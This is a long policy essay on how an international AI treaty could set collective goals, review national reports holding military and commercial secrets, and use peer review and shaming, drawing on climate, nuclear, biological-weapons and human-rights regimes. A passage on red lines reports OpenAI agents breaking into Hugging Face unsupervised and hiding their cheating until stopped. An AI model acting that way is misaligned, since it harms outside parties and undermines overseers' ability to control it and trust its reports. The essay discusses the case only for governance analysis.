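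A temperature limit therefore implies a limit on total emissions, called a carbon budget. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh et al., 2026) estimates that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C by 2025, which leaves 0.13 °C before the 1.5 °C limit. Dividing that by the slope gives about 290 billion tonnes. *Key indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026) gives a much smaller budget, partly because it has to leave room for warming from other gases: 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. People emitted about 43 billion tonnes in 2025, so at that rate the budget would last about three years.

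Scientists can compare the pledges with the same budget. Suppose the NDCs together would allow emissions of 350 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2026 and 2035 (an invented figure). That is 220 billion tonnes over budget, and given how warming rises with cumulative emissions, the excess would add about 0.1 °C. A stocktake can therefore measure the shortfall in tonnes or degrees, even though no government had to agree its pledge with any other.

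This works because emissions are measurable, they add up across countries, and statisticians can attribute nearly all of them to a particular state. The accounting is imperfect, though. National inventories for 2023 add up to 45.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while Forster and colleagues estimate 56.3 billion, mainly because governments count extra forest growth on land they manage as a removal. The carbon budget also changes as estimates are revised. It was 500 billion tonnes at the start of 2020 and has since fallen by 370 billion. Six years of emissions explain only about 250 billion of that fall, and revised estimates explain the rest. An AI goal could likewise be useful without being exact.

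### Biodiversity targets and their 2020 result

Some treaties operate without a single physical number as their goal. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the 20 Aichi targets, most of them with a 2020 deadline. Governments then wrote national targets and reported on them, much as under pledge-and-review. Some of the Aichi targets were precise, such as protecting 17 per cent of the world's land and 10 per cent of its seas, but others were vague. One required governments and businesses to have "taken steps" towards sustainable production and consumption, or to have carried out plans for it.

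In 2020 the Convention's secretariat reported in its fifth *Global Biodiversity Outlook* that the world had fully met none of the 20 targets and partially met six. Its reviewers had to split the targets into 60 elements, and found that the world had achieved 7, made progress on 38, and made no progress or moved backwards on 13. They couldn't judge the other two. But governments reported that more than a third of their national targets were on track. Both findings could be true because fewer than a quarter of the national targets matched the global ones well in scope and ambition.

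The target for protected areas failed in a way that matters for AI. Governments came close to the percentages, which only required them to designate areas, but made much less progress on the harder requirements that the areas be well managed and include the most important habitats.

The Aichi review had some value because it established publicly that governments had failed. But it could not measure how far short they had fallen overall, or determine how much more each would have to promise next time.

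### Four candidate goals for AI

| Collective goal | Measurable? | Adds up across states? | Attributable to a state? | What a stocktake could report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe below a ceiling | No | Roughly, if the risks are independent | Only by guesswork | The spread of expert opinion |
| Keep the growth of computing capacity below an agreed rate | Yes, roughly | Yes | Yes, by where the chips are | Whether planned growth exceeds the limit, and by how much |
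| Have independent testers examine every frontier model | Yes, if states agree on which models count | Yes, as a count | Yes | Which models nobody has tested |
| Keep every state behind a list of red lines | Depends on the line | No | Usually | Known breaches and near misses |

A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe comes closest to what people want from AI safety, and in theory governments could divide it up. If ten developers each ran an independent risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk would be just under 1 per cent a year. But nobody can supply the real numbers. The UN's scientific panel on AI gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control in its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Nor can anyone work the numbers out from experience, because it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident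 that the yearly risk was below one in a thousand.

Nuclear regulators use numerical ceilings on risk. The American benchmark is that a reactor's core should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate that figure by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. They have no comparable failure rates for the ways an AI agent might escape control, so each government would rely on whichever expert guess suited it.

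Computing capacity is AI's closest equivalent to carbon. Suppose the world has 100 units, with 75 in the United States, 15 in China and 10 elsewhere, which is the split the UN panel estimates for the largest supercomputers. Suppose also that countries agree to limit growth to 50 per cent in a year, for a total of 150 units. If the United States plans to grow by 60 per cent, China by 100 per cent and the others by 50 per cent, the total will be 165. A stocktake could show that the plans exceed the limit by 10 per cent, and that the American and Chinese plans are each 7.5 units above a proportional share. China would probably object to proportional shares, since equal percentage growth would widen the American lead from 60 units to 90.

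A compute goal has no equivalent of the 0.45 °C. No scientist can say how much danger another unit of computing capacity adds. If algorithms also became three times as efficient, 50 per cent more capacity would allow 4.5 times as much effective training. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's preliminary report in July found that reliable methods of control lag behind what AI agents can do. A safe rate of growth would depend on how quickly those methods improve, and nobody has a measure of that. Governments could therefore keep within the limit for years without knowing whether it was low enough.

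A goal of independent testing for every frontier model avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't require deriving a number from a theory of danger. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. With such a framework, a stocktake could report, for example, that 18 models met the definition of a frontier model, that testers had examined 15, and which states were home to the developers of the other three. The list of untested models would matter more than the percentage tested, since one of them might be the most dangerous.

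This goal could fail as the protected-area target did, with governments reaching full coverage through quick, superficial tests. The stocktake would have to report how long the testers had, whether they could switch off the model's safeguards, and what the developer did about the faults they found. Even if every model were tested this way, models could still become more dangerous. The goal is still the best candidate for a first stocktake, because the stocktake could identify each untested model and a government could have it tested before the next round. By contrast, a finding that global computing capacity was 10 per cent too high would leave governments arguing over who should cut.

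### Prohibitions that need no sum

Supporters of red lines can reply that AI safety can have a collective goal without adding up countries' pledges. Carbon pledges need a total because every tonne does a little harm. If a single model could help someone start a pandemic, the goal is for nobody to build it, and a shared prohibition would set that goal.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the journalist Maria Ressa presented at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By late November 2026, governments had not reached one. Civil society groups later asked the organisers of a UN meeting on AI for specific prohibitions, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. These include bans on mass surveillance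 using biometric data, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

Arms control shows that a prohibition can work without adding up national contributions if someone can check compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors confirmed in 2023 that member states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Investigators also concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining, so a clear finding was possible even when a state broke the ban. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

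Some AI red lines would be fairly easy to check. Governments could enforce a ban on unlicensed training runs above a certain size by monitoring chips and data centres. A red line against "manipulative design" would be closer to the vaguer Aichi targets. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* quotes a similarly vague principle from the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control".

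Even after an incident, it would be hard to decide whether a ban on losing control of an AI system had been broken. The UN panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), treats control as lost once people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous system. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human directing the individual steps, and they tried to hide some of their cheating before OpenAI eventually stopped them. OpenAI could argue that it had kept control, while Hugging Face could argue that control is not reliable if it fails for days. The panel said only that stopping the agents gave no assurance about more capable ones.

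A prohibition also fits poorly with self-set pledges. If each government wrote its own list of red lines, most would list things they did not intend to do. The treaty would need one short list for everyone, and national AI commitments could then set out the laws, tests and inspectors each government would use to enforce it. The stocktake would identify states that had no such enforcement, because developers could still build a dangerous model in any country that had the chips but enforced the ban poorly. It would also need to report near misses, such as a model that came close to a forbidden ability in tests. Otherwise it would have nothing to report until a state crossed a line, when it might be too late to act.

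### Who could take stock

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that could share the work: a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs it with Ressa. It published its brief on the OpenAI agents about ten weeks after the break-in, which suggests that it could review progress far more often than the climate stocktake, which takes place every five years. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel also pointed out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a good reason to pool reports even without a numerical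 goal.

The panel would have some weaknesses as a stocktaker. The General Assembly confined it to non-military AI and asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Bengio and Ressa went further and declined to make policy recommendations in the preliminary report, saying that these would politicise the evidence. The panel's mandate runs for only three years. The UN does not review or approve its findings, which makes it faster and more independent than the IPCC, whose summaries governments approve line by line. But that approval also makes it hard for governments to disown the findings when they negotiate, an advantage the AI panel lacks.

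The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs saw four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. Governments broadly agreed that:

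- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity;
- unequal access to computing power, data and skills persists;
- human rights, and children in particular, need protection;
- no single government or company can govern AI alone.

None of the four has a number or a date. The General Assembly designed the Dialogue as a forum that does not negotiate, and Camelli and de Mooij note that it received no new money from the UN's regular budget. Aneja and Gupta argue in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that it has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They also criticise the absence of the United States, though Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser attended and spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

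Governments' statements in Geneva suggest that universal access to AI would be the easiest goal for them to adopt. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds that they disagreed about human rights, which the EU, Australia and Uruguay stressed and the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China never mentioned. They also said very little about where states could discuss AI as a danger to peace. Universal access was the theme that recurred and that might produce commitments. A target for access would be measurable and popular, but it would not restrain anyone.

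The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that. WAM (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has urged governments to explore an institution like the one in the Call for Control, which could also enable verification. Such a body could measure states against a goal if they agreed on one.

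The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, is older than both UN bodies. According to the UK government, the plan for it dates from the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Its experts review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well developers can reduce them, but they do not review the conduct of states. Its main contribution to a stocktake may be its vocabulary. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk already appear in Chinese AI law.

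Both scientific bodies depend heavily on what developers tell them. The UN panel drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research for its September brief. In July it warned that existing safety tools often rely on limited test data from companies, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. To assess testing coverage, the panel would need a complete list of frontier models, which a treaty could require governments to supply.

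## How experts could review reports that contain commercial and military secrets

A complete list of a country's frontier models would reveal to other governments what its companies had built and, in some cases, what its armed forces were about to use. Reviewers of AI reports would therefore constantly handle information that a rival would want to steal. Climate reviewers seldom do, because emission inventories reveal much less.

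### What a national AI report would contain

A useful report would have at least four parts, and publishing each of them would harm different people.

| Item | What reviewers would need | Who could suffer if it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Developer, dates, place and training compute | The developer, whose rivals would learn its plans; the state, if the model is for its armed forces |
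| Evaluation results | Scores, the testers' time and access, and what the developer fixed | The developer, which might lose customers; the public, if the results showed criminals which model to steal or misuse |
| Incidents | What happened, how long it lasted and whom it affected | The victim and the public, while the weakness remains open; the developer, which might face lawsuits |
| Security of model weights | Who can reach the weights, and which attacks would probably succeed | Everyone, if an attacker read it |

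Some of this harm fades with time. The size of a training run planned for next spring is a valuable secret, but a year after the model's release most competitors will have made a good guess. A software flaw stops being dangerous once users install the fix, but a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous. A treaty could therefore let governments delay publishing many items instead of withholding them permanently. It would also need a rule against keeping information secret only to spare someone embarrassment. For example, it could require the state to say who publication would harm and for how long.

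Four existing systems show different ways to divide readers from secrets.

| System | Who reports | Who reads | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | States, every two years | Experts whom governments have nominated, then the other parties | Whatever the state marks as confidential during the review |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | States, before each review meeting | The other member states | The debates, and anything that a state's own law protects |
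| Biological Weapons Convention | States, every year | Nobody has the job | The whole return, outside the membership, unless the state agrees to publish it |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Companies and other organisations | Anybody | Nothing |

### Paris: many reports, slow review

The UNFCCC's 2018 rules for Paris Agreement reviews deal with secrets in one paragraph. A state may mark information as confidential and should explain why. Reviewers must then keep it confidential, even after the review ends. Governments nominate the experts, the secretariat picks each team, and the rules require training but no security clearance. The same team can't review a state twice in a row. In climate policy this is a sensible way to keep reviewers and officials from becoming too close, but in AI it would double the number of foreigners who knew a country's secrets after two reviews.

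The first reports under these rules, known as biennial transparency reports, were due by 31 December 2024. Around 90 countries met the deadline, according to Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency*. The total rose to 105 parties by 27 February 2025 (Pingault and Martius, *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, 2025) and to 137 by the end of October 2026, covering some 85 per cent of global emissions (WAM, *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches*, 2026). The least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion, and they probably make up most of the parties that have not reported.

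Reviewing the reports has taken longer than collecting them. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Technical reviews advance climate transparency, reporting capacity* reported that 225 experts worked on the 29 reviews of early 2025, about eight per review. The secretariat managed 50 reviews in all of 2025, according to *Transparency Outlook* (Jigme, 2026), a presentation by one of its managers. After the expert review, each state answers other governments' questions in an open session. Only 12 states had done this by the end of 2025. Another 37, including China, did so in June 2026, when 25 governments put 148 questions to them, according to UN Climate Change's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026).

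That month many developing countries were still waiting for their first review, according to UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026). The second reports are due on 31 December 2026. If an AI report went unreviewed for eighteen months, developers would by then have replaced most of the models it described. Many countries also relied heavily on international consultants to prepare their climate reports. If they did the same for AI, the consultants would see the secrets before any reviewer did.

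The rules forbid reviewers to judge a state's NDC, assess whether its domestic action is adequate, or make political judgements. If a developing country says it needs easier reporting rules, reviewers have to accept that, but they can point out where a report departs from the rules that apply. They do this in a "recommendation" if the rule is binding and an "encouragement" if it isn't.

Under the same limits, AI reviewers could confirm that a government had tested twelve models but couldn't say that the tests were too easy. A treaty could partly get round this if its reporting rules required every state to describe how its testers worked. Reviewers could then object when a state left this out, without judging its policy, and readers of the published reports could judge the tests for themselves.

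### Nuclear safety: confidential questions between states

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a closer match for AI, because its reports concern dangerous machines that private companies often own. It took effect in October 1996 and had 81 parties by June 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*. It covers civil nuclear power stations on land and involves no plant inspections. Each state reports on how it has carried out broad safety obligations, and the others question it at a review meeting, normally every three years.

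Article 27 leaves states free to protect trade secrets and national security information under their own laws. Other governments may use protected information only for the purpose for which they received it, and the debates are confidential. A regulator can therefore admit a weakness to foreign colleagues without making it public.

When a review is confidential, outsiders learn little about how hard the questions were. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Switzerland* (2026) is marked "Restricted", although the Swiss regulator, ENSI, has put it on its website. It concludes that Switzerland complied with three articles, because it submitted its report on time, attended the meeting, gave a presentation and answered questions. On safety itself, it lists four areas of good performance and one challenge, adopting a national strategy for keeping enough skilled people. ENSI's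 *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026) announced a "positive result". The challenge is more useful than that overall result, because other governments can ask at the next meeting what Switzerland has done about it.

The members have been less willing to accept technical standards. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, an extraordinary meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to Article 18, on design and construction, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). Designers of new plants would have had to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-lasting contamination outside the site. Owners of existing plants would have had to upgrade them, as ENSI's *Preliminary information from 17 March 2023* (2023) explains, and that could be very expensive.

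The 2014 review meeting sent the proposal to a diplomatic conference, and the United States was among its opponents. It failed to gain consensus in February 2015, and 72 countries instead declared that they intended to keep improving in that area (World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*). This Vienna Declaration has no legal force, but it has been part of the review process since 2017, so governments can ask one another how well their old plants meet it. An AI treaty could likewise add questions whenever testing methods improved, without waiting years for an amendment. Anything that would force developers to rebuild what they already have would probably meet the same resistance.

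### Biological weapons: returns without reviewers

Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have filed yearly returns, known as confidence-building measures, about high-security laboratories, biodefence research, unusual disease outbreaks and similar matters. The deadline is 15 April, but the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* says a late return "is much better than failing to make a submission at all". Participation has grown for about a decade. CBW Events (2025) counted 106 returns in 2023, the first year with more than a hundred, then 113 in 2024 and 101 by August 2025. The Convention has nearly 190 members, so about four in ten filed nothing even in 2024.

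No review follows when states submit their confidence-building returns under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues attribute the returns' limited value to low participation, doubts about accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page links only to the returns that states have agreed to make public. CBW Events adds that uncertainty about what the returns achieve may discourage governments from filing them. Officials also have little reason to fill in the forms carefully if they suspect that nobody will read them.

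*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that defectors, not states' own returns, exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. It also notes that the United States rejected a proposed verification method over concerns about proprietary information. American AI developers could raise the same objection as the drug companies did, with at least as much money at stake. In August 2026 a working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention met for the ninth time, with transparency measures still on its agenda (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

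### Hiroshima: everything public and nothing checked

AI developers already have something like a common report. In 2023 the G7's Hiroshima Process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire based on the code's 11 actions. The first round drew 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that committed at the launch to take part. Seven are Japanese and six are American, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and none is Chinese or European. The OECD issued a revised questionnaire in June 2026 and asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis (OECD (2026)).

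The OECD publishes companies' answers in full and stresses that taking part is voluntary. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that being listed is not an endorsement or certification. The OECD compares the answers, but nobody visits the companies to check them. Because competitors, customers and journalists can read the answers, companies have good reason to leave out anything damaging. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 would not fill this gap, because it provides for publishing only the "non-sensitive findings" of evaluations (Government of the Netherlands) and does not specify who would read the rest.

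### A report in four layers

An AI treaty could divide each national report according to who may read it. The first layer would be a public summary giving the number of training runs above the threshold, the number of models tested, the incidents and the progress of any promised laws. It would also index everything the state had withheld, with one line per item stating the type of information, who would be harmed by its release and until what date. If one government withheld forty items and a similar country withheld three, journalists and other governments would know which to question first.

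A restricted annex would hold exact compute figures, test scores and full accounts of incidents. Only the review team and a few secretariat staff would see it. Any intelligence service would want an archive of every country's AI weaknesses, so the staff should keep it on computers with no outside connection and leave out the most sensitive details. Security audits of model weights, for example, should never leave the country they describe.

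Experts would have to read those audits on site, in a room that the reporting state controls, and could not take copies away. They would write a short finding. The state could remove secrets from it but couldn't change the conclusion. The START nuclear treaties offer a precedent. Wasil and colleagues describe how an American agency escorted Russian inspectors around US facilities and a joint commission settled disputes in confidence.

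Choosing the experts would be the hardest part. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Jeffrey Ding, finds that countries need a high degree of trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, since each side risks exposing sensitive information. The United States would probably refuse to let Chinese experts read its developers' security audits, and China would probably refuse American experts. Each state could have the right to reject a limited number of experts, so that it couldn't turn down everyone but its friends. The United States and China might both accept teams from countries such as Norway or Singapore. But many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to judge a test are current or former employees of the developers.

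In the last layer, reviewers would compare the report with public data on chips and electricity. Suppose a state reports that its developers have 30,000 advanced chips, but export records show that 150,000 arrived. If the missing 120,000 are as fast as Nvidia's H100 in practice, they could complete a training run of about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, while drawing some 170 megawatts. Reviewers could look for that load in electricity data and satellite pictures. Since the load alone would not show whether the chips were training a model, reviewers would use the comparison to decide what to ask, and the on-site readers would have to find the answer. The two sides in START promised not to interfere with each other's satellite monitoring, and an AI treaty could similarly forbid states from disguising data centres.

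Some of these layers would be more robust than others. Russia halted American inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START, the last of those treaties, six months later. Both countries said they would stay within the limits, but it became harder to confirm that they had. On-site reading would probably also be the first layer to stop in a dispute over AI, but satellites and export records would still work.

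The workload is manageable if full review applies only to states with frontier developers or very large data centres. Reviewing a dozen such states with eight experts each would take about a hundred people, who would have to finish in two or three months rather than the twelve that the Paris rules allow. For other states, the secretariat could quickly check reports for completeness, as the climate secretariat does with some emission inventories.

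### A test result that the military wants

Suppose a national testing institute finds that a new model, working alone, can break into the control systems of electricity substations. It succeeds on 7 of 20 test systems, which crosses the threshold in the country's AI commitment, so the developer may not release the model until safeguards are ready. The armed forces, however, want to use the model against an enemy's power grid, and they would prefer that nobody repaired the flaws it found.

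| Layer | What it would show | What the armed forces would dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | One model has crossed the cyberattack threshold, and the developer is holding it back | Rivals learn that the ability exists |
| Restricted annex | The score of 7 out of 20, the testers' time and access, the safeguards required | Rivals may learn how reliable it is |
| On-site reading | Test logs without the names of the software or its flaws; records showing that release is blocked | Foreigners see the logs at all |
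| Chips and power | Probably nothing, since tests use little compute | Nothing |

If the government fills in all four layers honestly, two or three cleared experts could confirm that the institute applied the threshold correctly and that the developer kept the model off the market. They could also ask whether anyone had warned the makers of the substation software. The government could decline to answer on national security grounds, and the experts could then record only that it had declined.

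But the armed forces might classify the result before anyone writes the report, and the ministry responsible might then leave it out without knowing that it existed. To prevent this, the treaty could require an entry for every model above the compute threshold under every type of test, even if the entry was only "withheld". Reviewers could then spot a model that appeared among the training runs but had no cyberattack entry. However, a single "withheld" would show rival spies which model to study. A state could avoid that by always withholding all its cyberattack scores from the public, provided that the cleared experts could still read them.

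Even a perfect review would leave the main danger in place. The commitment forbids public release but does not mention military use, so the experts would have to report full compliance even if an army were preparing to use the model. The negotiators, not the reviewers, would have to decide whether a treaty should cover military use.

### What would remain beyond review

No government is likely to let outside experts review a model that it trained for its own armed forces or spies. The nuclear safety convention and the Council of Europe's AI convention both exclude military work. But a military reactor is separate from a civil power station, while the same AI model can serve both a bank and an army. A state could therefore avoid review of an awkward project by transferring it to the defence ministry.

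Reviewers also can't read what nobody has written down. If testers never looked for an ability, it won't appear in the logs. If an attacker copied a model's weights without leaving a trace, the developer would still have the original and might not notice, so the government could honestly report no thefts. Records of chips and power use also wouldn't reveal a better algorithm that let a small team train a dangerous model below the reporting threshold.

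## Whether peer review and public criticism change what states do

A Paris-style treaty gives nobody the power to punish a state when reviewers find that it has broken its AI commitment or that the commitment required almost nothing. Any effect therefore has to come from naming and shaming, which means publicly identifying states that fall short in order to damage their reputations. Other governments might see the state as an unreliable partner, its voters might turn against the policy, or banks and investors might charge more to do business there because they consider it riskier.

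Officials often assume that peer review and public criticism change what states do. *Making transparent the accountability deficit in the global climate regime* collects statements by the European Commission, the UNFCCC and others that reporting under the Paris Agreement brings accountability, and disputes that claim.

### What voters make of foreign criticism

*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, by Tingley and Tomz, provides the best evidence on voters. It reports four survey experiments with American adults. In the first, in autumn 2018, 2,884 participants read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent. The researchers then varied at random what the government did next and whether "many countries" said it should be ashamed. Because of this random assignment, differences in approval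 between those who read the criticism and those who did not can be attributed to the criticism.

| What the government did after pledging 25% | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Criticism mattered only when the government had done part of what it promised. Most people disapproved of a government that did nothing and approved of one that kept its word, whether or not foreigners criticised it. Without criticism, a government that went from a 5 per cent cut to the full 25 per cent it had promised gained only 9 points of approval. If foreigners criticised it until it complied and then stopped, it gained about 30.

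In the same figures, going from no laws to a 5 per cent cut earned the government 47 points without criticism but only 26 with it. Shaming thus gives a government more reason to make the full cut but less reason to make a small one, which is a drawback if it never intended to do more.

Under a treaty with self-set pledges, a government could promise a cut of only 5 per cent and deliver it in full. The experiment did not test how voters would judge this, because the pledge was always 25 per cent. They might judge it as leniently as they judged full compliance, or treat it like the small cut. A national AI commitment that only summarised existing law would raise the same question.

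Governments can also limit the loss of approval by responding to criticism. When 1,160 further participants read that the government had apologised and promised to do more, the loss for the 5 per cent cut shrank from 22 points to 8. When another 1,214 read that it had told foreigners not to meddle, the loss shrank only to 16. Defiance helped among Republicans and independents but backfired among Democrats. A last experiment, with 2,878 people in January 2021, varied who did the criticising. Approval fell by 13 to 19 points whether the critics were allies, other countries or both.

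These effects are probably close to the upper limit, because every participant in the shamed groups read the criticism, while many real voters would never hear of a foreign review of their country's AI policy. Tingley and Tomz also warn that shaming may work differently on other issues, and suggest that its effect may depend on whether the critics' demands threaten a country's sovereignty. American officials already describe AI institutions as a threat to sovereignty.

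### Where negotiators expect it to work

For a 2023 *PNAS* article, Dannenberg, Lumkowsky, Carlton and Victor surveyed people who had registered for the UN climate conferences. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, the sample had more than 800 diplomatic and scientific experts. Of these, 77 per cent agreed with using the Paris reports to compare countries' efforts, and 57 per cent expected naming and shaming to substantially affect their own country's climate policy.

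The respondents who expected the most from shaming tended to come from democracies with good political institutions, strong public concern about climate change, and ambitious and credible pledges. Much of Europe fits this description. The researchers also expect shaming to work in the United States, but less well, and least well in countries such as China that lack strong democratic institutions.

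This survey records the opinions of people who have spent years in the process, so it can't show that shaming changed any policy. Climate Strategies' *Transparency Adherence Indices* suggests another possible explanation for the pattern, which is that more ambitious countries may be better at following the reporting rules, so that transparency follows political developments instead of shaping them. Even if shaming works as the respondents expect, it mostly keeps willing countries on course. Victor's team points to Europe after Russia cut gas supplies, when governments could have gone back to coal but largely kept to their climate goals.

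Respondents wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the UN to do the shaming. Carlton points out that those organisations exist to get countries to cooperate and don't "put countries on blast", and that campaigners and journalists do this more effectively. The UN's scientific panel on AI would have the same difficulty because it is instructed to be "non-prescriptive".

### Three regimes that review states

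Governments already review one another on human rights, bribery and money laundering, and the consequences of a bad review differ a great deal.

| Regime | Who judges | What happens after a bad review |
|---|---|---|
| UN Universal Periodic Review | Any other government, which chooses what to say | The state announces which recommendations it accepts, and faces another review about four and a half years later |
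| OECD anti-bribery reviews | Officials from two member states, then the whole working group | The state reports back, and the group can send another team or issue a public warning |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Assessors from other members, then the whole task force | The task force lists the state publicly, and banks draw their own conclusions |

All three regimes measure states against a common standard, rather than letting each state write its own rule on torture or bribery. Their results are therefore better evidence about reviews of common duties, such as reporting incidents, than about reviews of pledges that states set for themselves.

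### Friends and rivals at the United Nations

The UN set up the Universal Periodic Review in 2006, after its Commission on Human Rights had lost credibility because states sought seats there to protect themselves. Every member state has taken part. A state presents its record, and other governments then have 140 minutes to comment and make recommendations. When Tunisia was reviewed in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 governments that spoke used their time to congratulate it. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy. Less than three years later, a popular revolt drove out Tunisia's president.

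Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed all 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions of the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights, graded on a three-point scale from praise to demands for specific change. States accepted 96 per cent of the mildest recommendations and 56 per cent of the most demanding. Governments went easier on military allies, countries that voted as they did in the UN General Assembly and countries that received much of their aid. But states were more likely to accept criticism from a friendly government. If the critic's UN voting record was closer to the state's by one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference), the chance of acceptance was 6 percentage points higher, or 8 for the most demanding recommendations. States were also 5 or 6 points more likely to accept a recommendation from a government that sold them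 arms. Military alliances made no clear difference to acceptance once voting was taken into account, and the results for aid were inconsistent.

Terman and Voeten compared recommendations on the same type of issue and of the same severity to separate the effect of the relationship between states from the content of the criticism. They also controlled for each state's fixed tendency to criticise harshly or accept recommendations readily. However, allies talk beforehand, and may recommend in public only what they have heard the other government will accept. In that case, the friendship would explain which recommendations were made more than why they were accepted.

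Accepting a recommendation is also only a promise. Terman and Voeten cite a count by the organisation UPR Info, which found that by the middle of the cycle states had at least partly carried out 48 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 per cent of those they had not accepted. States presumably accept what they already plan to do, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the review. Terman and Voeten say they cannot tell from their findings whether the process improves human rights.

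This pattern creates a problem for reviews, which Terman explores in a later essay for Public Seminar. She argues that criticism between friendly states is more credible but harder to bring about, while criticism of rivals is common and often provokes defiance. Voters in the American experiments did not care who the critics were, but governments probably have more reason to care because they must keep dealing with those critics.

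### Bribery reviews that come back

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 requires each member to make it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. Officials from two other members lead each review, visiting the country to question prosecutors, companies and journalists. The OECD publishes the report, which the state under review can comment on but can't block. About two years later the state has to explain what it has done about each recommendation.

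Britain drew unusually strong criticism from the OECD's working group on bribery. In December 2006 its Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, a British manufacturer. The working group sent an extra review team, and in October 2008 it criticised Britain's continuing failure to reform its bribery laws. It also warned that foreign business partners and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully, which could have made it harder for those companies to do business. Parliament passed a strict Bribery Act in 2010. How much the reviews contributed is uncertain, because the BAE affair had already caused a scandal at home and American prosecutors were also pursuing the company.

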